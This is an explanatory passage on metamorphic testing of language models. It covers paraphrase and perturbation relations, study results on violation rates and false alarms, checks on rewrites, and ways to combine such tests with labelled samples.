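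Rules like these are called metamorphic relations. In the notation of Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, slightly simplified, a relation has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where f is the system, Rᵢ is a relation between two inputs and Rₒ is a relation between their outputs. If the inputs are related in one way, the outputs must be related in another. For a program that squares numbers, one such rule is x² = (−x)²: if x₂ = −x₁, then f(x₂) = f(x₁). A program that returns 49 for 7 and −49 for −7 violates it. For a language model, the rule might be that if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, then f(x₂) and f(x₁) must give the same answer.

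For the squaring program, the tester can negate a number and compare two numbers exactly, so a violation of the rule always means an error. With language, the paraphrase may be faulty, and it may be unclear whether two differently worded answers agree.

Even an exact relation is only a necessary condition. A program that returns x⁴ instead of x² satisfies the rule for every number.

### One test, step by step

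*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool that automates these tests for language models and illustrates it with a fault found in GPT-4o.

1. **Source input.** The tester starts with an existing text and question. The text defines a cirque as the area in which a glacier forms, and the question asks which geological features glaciers form.
2. **Transformation.** The tester chooses a relation, in this case that adding random spaces should not change the answer.
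3. **Follow-up input.** The tool adds the spaces.
4. **Two runs.** The model answers both versions under the same instruction, which is to use only the given text and to write "unknown" if it doesn't contain the answer. GPT-4o answers "unknown" to the source input and "cirque" to the follow-up.
5. **Comparison.** The tool checks whether the two answers mean the same.
6. **Verdict.** They don't, so the tool reports a violation.

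The test requires no knowledge of glaciers. The right answer is "unknown", because the text covers only where glaciers form and the instruction ruled out outside knowledge, such as the fact that glaciers carve cirques. The tool detects only that the two answers disagree, not which one is wrong.

The comparison depends on the kind of output. If the model has to choose from a few fixed labels, the tool checks for an exact match. Numerical scores may differ by up to 0.1. For free text, the tool calculates the cosine similarity of the two answers and counts them as the same if it is 0.8 or more and as different if it is below 0.4. Two answers with a similarity of 0.6 are neither, so they fail both a test that requires agreement and one that requires a difference. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that the similarity score has become part of the oracle.

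Metamorphic testing is attractive because each test takes little effort. Once someone has written a relation and the code to apply it, they can use it on any number of unlabelled inputs.

### Relations that require a change

An assistant that refuses every return passes any test that requires the answer to stay the same. To catch it, the tester needs a relation that requires the answer to change. For example, changing "I bought this 45 days ago" to "I bought this 20 days ago" should turn a "no" into a "yes".

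To use this relation, the tester has to know that the deadline lies between 20 and 45 days, which a paraphrase test doesn't require. Other relations require only that any change in the answer goes in a particular direction. If the shop accepts a return on one day, it should accept the same item on any earlier day, whatever the deadline is. But the assistant that always refuses passes that test too.

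*CheckList* brought these ideas into the testing of language software before chat models were common. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) used it to test commercial and research models with both labelled examples and metamorphic relations. The table gives results for Google's sentiment analysis service in late 2019.

| Kind of test | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality (labelled) | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is positive or neutral | 90.4% |
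| Invariance | Replacing one place name with another does not change the sentiment | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Adding "You are lame" does not make the sentiment more positive | 34.6% |

Their results for RoBERTa show why the labelled tests are necessary. The model was 91.3% accurate on the standard test of whether two questions are duplicates. Swapping the order of the questions, an invariance test, changed only 2.2% of its verdicts. Yet it wrongly called the questions duplicates in every labelled pair of the type "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?", and a model that makes this mistake in both orders passes the swapping test.

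Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023), in *METAL*, applied the approach to large language models. Their program generates hundreds of relations from templates covering several tasks and qualities, such as robustness and fairness. They tested three models but did not check by hand how many of the reported violations were real faults. Cho and colleagues made that check in a much larger study.

### A test of 36 relations

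Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for 24 language tasks from 44 of them. Most require the output to stay the same, and the next largest group requires it to differ. The total partly reflects how finely the papers divided the relations. For example, replacing any word with a synonym, replacing only nouns, and replacing words in only one part of the input count as three relations.

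They implemented 36 of the 191 and applied them to four tasks:

- answering questions about a passage;
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither;
- scoring the sentiment of film reviews;
- naming the relation between two people or things mentioned in a text.

Each task used a sample of 1,000 labelled examples. The models tested were GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model based on Mixtral. Ordinary code made the simple changes, such as adding spaces. Hermes 2 made the more complex ones, such as paraphrases, although it was also being tested.

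Cho and colleagues changed only the text the model had to work on and kept the instruction the same. Their results therefore don't show how the models would respond to reworded instructions like those Mizrahi and colleagues tested.

The outputs violated the relation in 18% of about 560,000 tests. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes. It varied much more between relations than between models, as the table shows for a selection of relations.

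| Change to the text | Required answer | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same | 10% |
| Extra spaces | Same | 12% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Synonyms | Same | 19% |
| Misspelled words | Same | 20% |
| Added negation | Different | 27% |
| Keywords removed | Different | 39% |
| Two names swapped, relation symmetrical | Same | 6% |
| Two names swapped, relation asymmetrical | Opposite | 80% |

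In the first row, the models received exactly the same text twice, and their answers still failed to match in 10% of tests. So some of the violations after a paraphrase would probably have occurred without it. But subtracting this 10% from the 17% for paraphrases would not give the effect of paraphrasing, because the tests without a change included a larger share of sentiment and relation-naming tasks, which generally had more violations.

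The 80% in the last row comes from texts in which the order of the names matters. If one person is another's parent, swapping their names should turn "parent" into "child". The models usually failed to reverse the relation. Cho and colleagues list this among the metamorphic relations with few false alarms, but they checked at most nine of its violations by hand.

### Consistent wrong answers

The examples had labels, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether the model answered the source input correctly. Combining the two checks gives four outcomes, whose percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.

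| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The relation held in about 80% of tests, but the source answer was wrong in about a third of these passing tests (27% of all tests). Cho and colleagues suggest that a model that gets the source input wrong will often get the follow-up wrong in the same way.

Relation naming inflates this share. Several answers can be correct for the same two names, but the researchers kept only one as the label, so a correct answer could count as wrong. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity".

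The metamorphic result also revealed little about the source answer when the tasks were considered separately. The last two columns are calculated from the study's rounded figures, so small differences between them are not meaningful.

| Task | Violations | Source answer wrong when relation held | Source answer wrong when relation violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 12% | 24% | 25% |
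| Whether one sentence follows from another | 17% | 28% | 32% |
| Sentiment | 25% | 18% | 19% |
| Relation naming | 32% | 86% | 88% |

In each of the four tasks, the source answer was about as likely to be wrong when the relation held as when it was violated, so passing the test was almost no evidence that the source answer was right. With the tasks combined, 34% of source answers were wrong when the relation held and about 48% when it was violated, but most of that gap exists because the relation-naming task had both more violations and more answers marked wrong.

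These figures average over all the relations, including some that badly damaged the text. A carefully checked paraphrase might give better evidence, but a relation that only compares answers cannot detect an error that affects both in the same way.

Metamorphic testing adds information in the 11% of tests where the source answer was right but the relation was violated. Checking only the original inputs against their labels would have missed all of these violations. Some are false alarms, but in the others the model probably got the altered input wrong.

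### Real faults and false alarms

To estimate how many violations were real faults, Cho and colleagues randomly sampled three from each combination of model, task and relation, 967 in total. Three of the researchers divided these up, judged them by hand and classed 62% as real. Combinations with few violations count as much in this sample as those with many, so the share of real faults among all violations could be higher or lower. The false alarm rate varied from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task.

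Faulty changes to the input caused the most false alarms. One edit meant to misspell a word turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, and a person might not understand the result either. Other edits were too small for relations that require a different answer. If the meaning stays almost the same, the model is right to repeat its answer.

Whether a change is faulty can depend on the task. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review keeps it positive, so it shouldn't affect a model that chooses between "positive" and "negative". But it might reasonably raise a numerical sentiment score, which is what Cho and colleagues asked for.

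Most of the other false alarms came from how outputs were compared. In the question-answering task, 31% of the false alarms occurred because "unknown" and a longer statement with the same meaning got too low a similarity score to count as a match. In relation naming, 24% came from pairs of different answers that were both correct, such as "son" and "successor" for Charles II's relation to Charles I. The task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another had no such errors, because it allowed only three fixed labels as answers.

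#### Running the violations again

Cho and colleagues reran about 99,000 violations nine times each with the same inputs. Counting the first run, 28% failed all ten times and 62% failed more than half the time. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That seems too optimistic, since the other 38% failed in at most half of the runs, and unchanged text produced a 10% violation rate. They also reran only failed tests, so the results don't show how many tests passed once by luck.

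Repeated failure is a poor way to identify real faults. Among the violations judged by hand, 21% of the real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty changes to the input. If an edit changes what a question means, a good model will answer it differently from the original in every run. Rerunning is better at removing false alarms caused by the comparison of outputs, of which at most 11% recurred all ten times.

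### Checking the rewrites

The obvious remedy for faulty rewrites is to check them before running the test. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested automatic checks on small classifiers for film reviews, news stories and software issue reports. The largest had about 500 million parameters. In the version of the method that worked best, each test went through four steps:

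1. A program masks each word in turn to find the one that most affects the classifier's verdict.
2. GPT-OSS-20B removes that word or replaces it with a weaker one, such as "good" for "superb".
3. Another model estimates the probability that the original text implies the new one, and the probability that the new text implies the original. The lower of the two must be above 0.08.
4. GPT-2 measures how improbable each text is. The rewrite fails if the logarithm of its perplexity is more than 0.3 above the original's.

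Checking implication in both directions matters because a rewrite can lose information without contradicting the original. "The acting was superb, but the plot was weak" implies "The plot was weak", but the second sentence does not imply the first.

The checks changed which method looked best at finding faults. When a program deleted the most influential word from film reviews, the classifier DistilBERT changed its output in 17.57% of cases. That figure fell to 1.71% after the checks, because most of the apparent successes did not pass them. For rewrites by GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 7.10% to 2.54%.

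Crowd workers judged a sample of the rewrites and found that 94.7% of those the implication check had accepted kept the correct label, but so did 66 of the 108 it had rejected. The check removes most of the bad tests but also many good ones, so it can make a classifier look more stable than it is.

The limit of 0.08 is also very low, and some doubtful rewrites get through. One printed example comes from another version of the method, in which the language model inserts a misleading word. It turns "It provides a fresh perspective" into "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". This rewrite passes both checks by Chen and Besenk's scores, but many readers would call the new sentence negative, so a classifier that changed its label could be correct.

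Choosing words by their influence raised the rate of verified failures only slightly, from 3.91% with randomly chosen words to 4.63%. But it did expose some shortcuts. For example, removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed one classifier's choice of topic. Because the method searches for words likely to cause failures, its failure rates don't estimate how often ordinary rewording would cause failures.

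Testers can also reduce false alarms by choosing tasks whose outputs a program can compare reliably. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, surveyed 93 studies, 70 of which used metamorphic testing on language models or systems built on them. Some of these studies took code generated from two phrasings of a request, ran both versions on the same inputs and compared the results. Others ran database queries. For example, if a user adds a condition to a request for records, the new query should return a subset of the original results. Testers then don't have to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, although the reworded request can still be faulty.

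The survey also notes that a relation that is too strict produces false alarms, while one that is too lenient misses errors. Cho and colleagues tested a very lenient relation: if sentence 1 implies sentence 2, and sentence 2 implies sentence 3, the model must not say that 1 and 3 contradict each other. The models almost never violated this rule, even though the source answer was wrong in 27% of the tests.

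Language models can now propose relations, but according to Zheng and colleagues, many of their proposals sound plausible but are wrong. The survey also criticises the common practice of running each test only once or a few times, and recommends repeated runs and statistical tests.

### What a passed suite supports

Suppose the shop's assistant passes a suite of 299 paraphrase tests. This shows that its answers agreed, by the chosen comparison, on those 299 pairs in those runs. If the tester drew the pairs at random, the 1% bound for 299 passes applies here too, but it limits the rate of disagreement within pairs from the same source rather than the rate of wrong answers.

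Passing a test with one transformation is weak evidence that a model will pass with another. In Cho and colleagues' tests, the same three models had a violation rate of 12% with extra spaces and 20% with misspellings. A suite that contains only paraphrases also can't detect failures that depend on typing errors or sentence order.

A pass also doesn't show that the answers are correct, even if the suite includes relations that require the answer to change. An assistant that has the refund policy backwards, accepting late returns and refusing early ones, gives consistent answers to paraphrases. It also changes its answer when the customer changes 45 days to 20. Only a test that checks answers against the actual policy can reveal the error, and a single labelled question would be enough here.

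### Combining relations with labels and sampling

Chen and colleagues intended metamorphic testing to be used alongside other ways of choosing tests, and it can be used that way with language models too. A label for one message also applies to every faithful paraphrase of it, so the tester can mark each response right or wrong as well as compare the responses. Most of the earlier experiments on accuracy marked responses this way.

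Cho and colleagues suggest that when labels are scarce, testers use metamorphic tests to find inputs on which the model is inconsistent, then have people label those. This is an efficient way to find faults, but it would miss most wrong answers. In their question-answering task, about seven in eight wrong source answers occurred in tests where the relation held.

A tester can estimate how many consistent errors a metamorphic suite misses by also labelling a random sample of the cases that passed. Suppose a shop has 10,000 unlabelled messages. It creates one paraphrase of each and finds that the assistant's answers disagree on 1,200 pairs. A person checks 200 of these, chosen at random, and finds that 124 are real faults, which suggests about 740 in all. The person also checks a random 300 of the 8,800 pairs that agreed and finds that both answers are wrong in 60. This suggests about 1,760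 consistent errors, more than twice the estimate for the pairs that disagreed.

The choice of source inputs also matters. *PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) extends proportional sampling, which Chen, Tse and Yu had reviewed for ordinary tests, to metamorphic tests. If half of the shop's messages are about refunds, a third about delivery and a sixth about faulty goods, then 300 source messages should include 150, 100 and 50 of these, respectively. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as with ordinary tests, proportional sampling is never worse than purely random selection at finding a violation. Each test needs at least two model calls, so there are more calls than source messages.

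Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations suited to the system and rerunning the suite whenever the model or prompt changes. If the pairs stay the same, most of the faulty ones will stay faulty, so a sudden rise in violations probably reflects a change in the system. A fall is harder to interpret. The new version may handle rewording better, or it may give the same wrong answer to both phrasings where the old version got one right. Running a small labelled set alongside the suite can help distinguish these cases, because accuracy should rise in the first and fall in the second.
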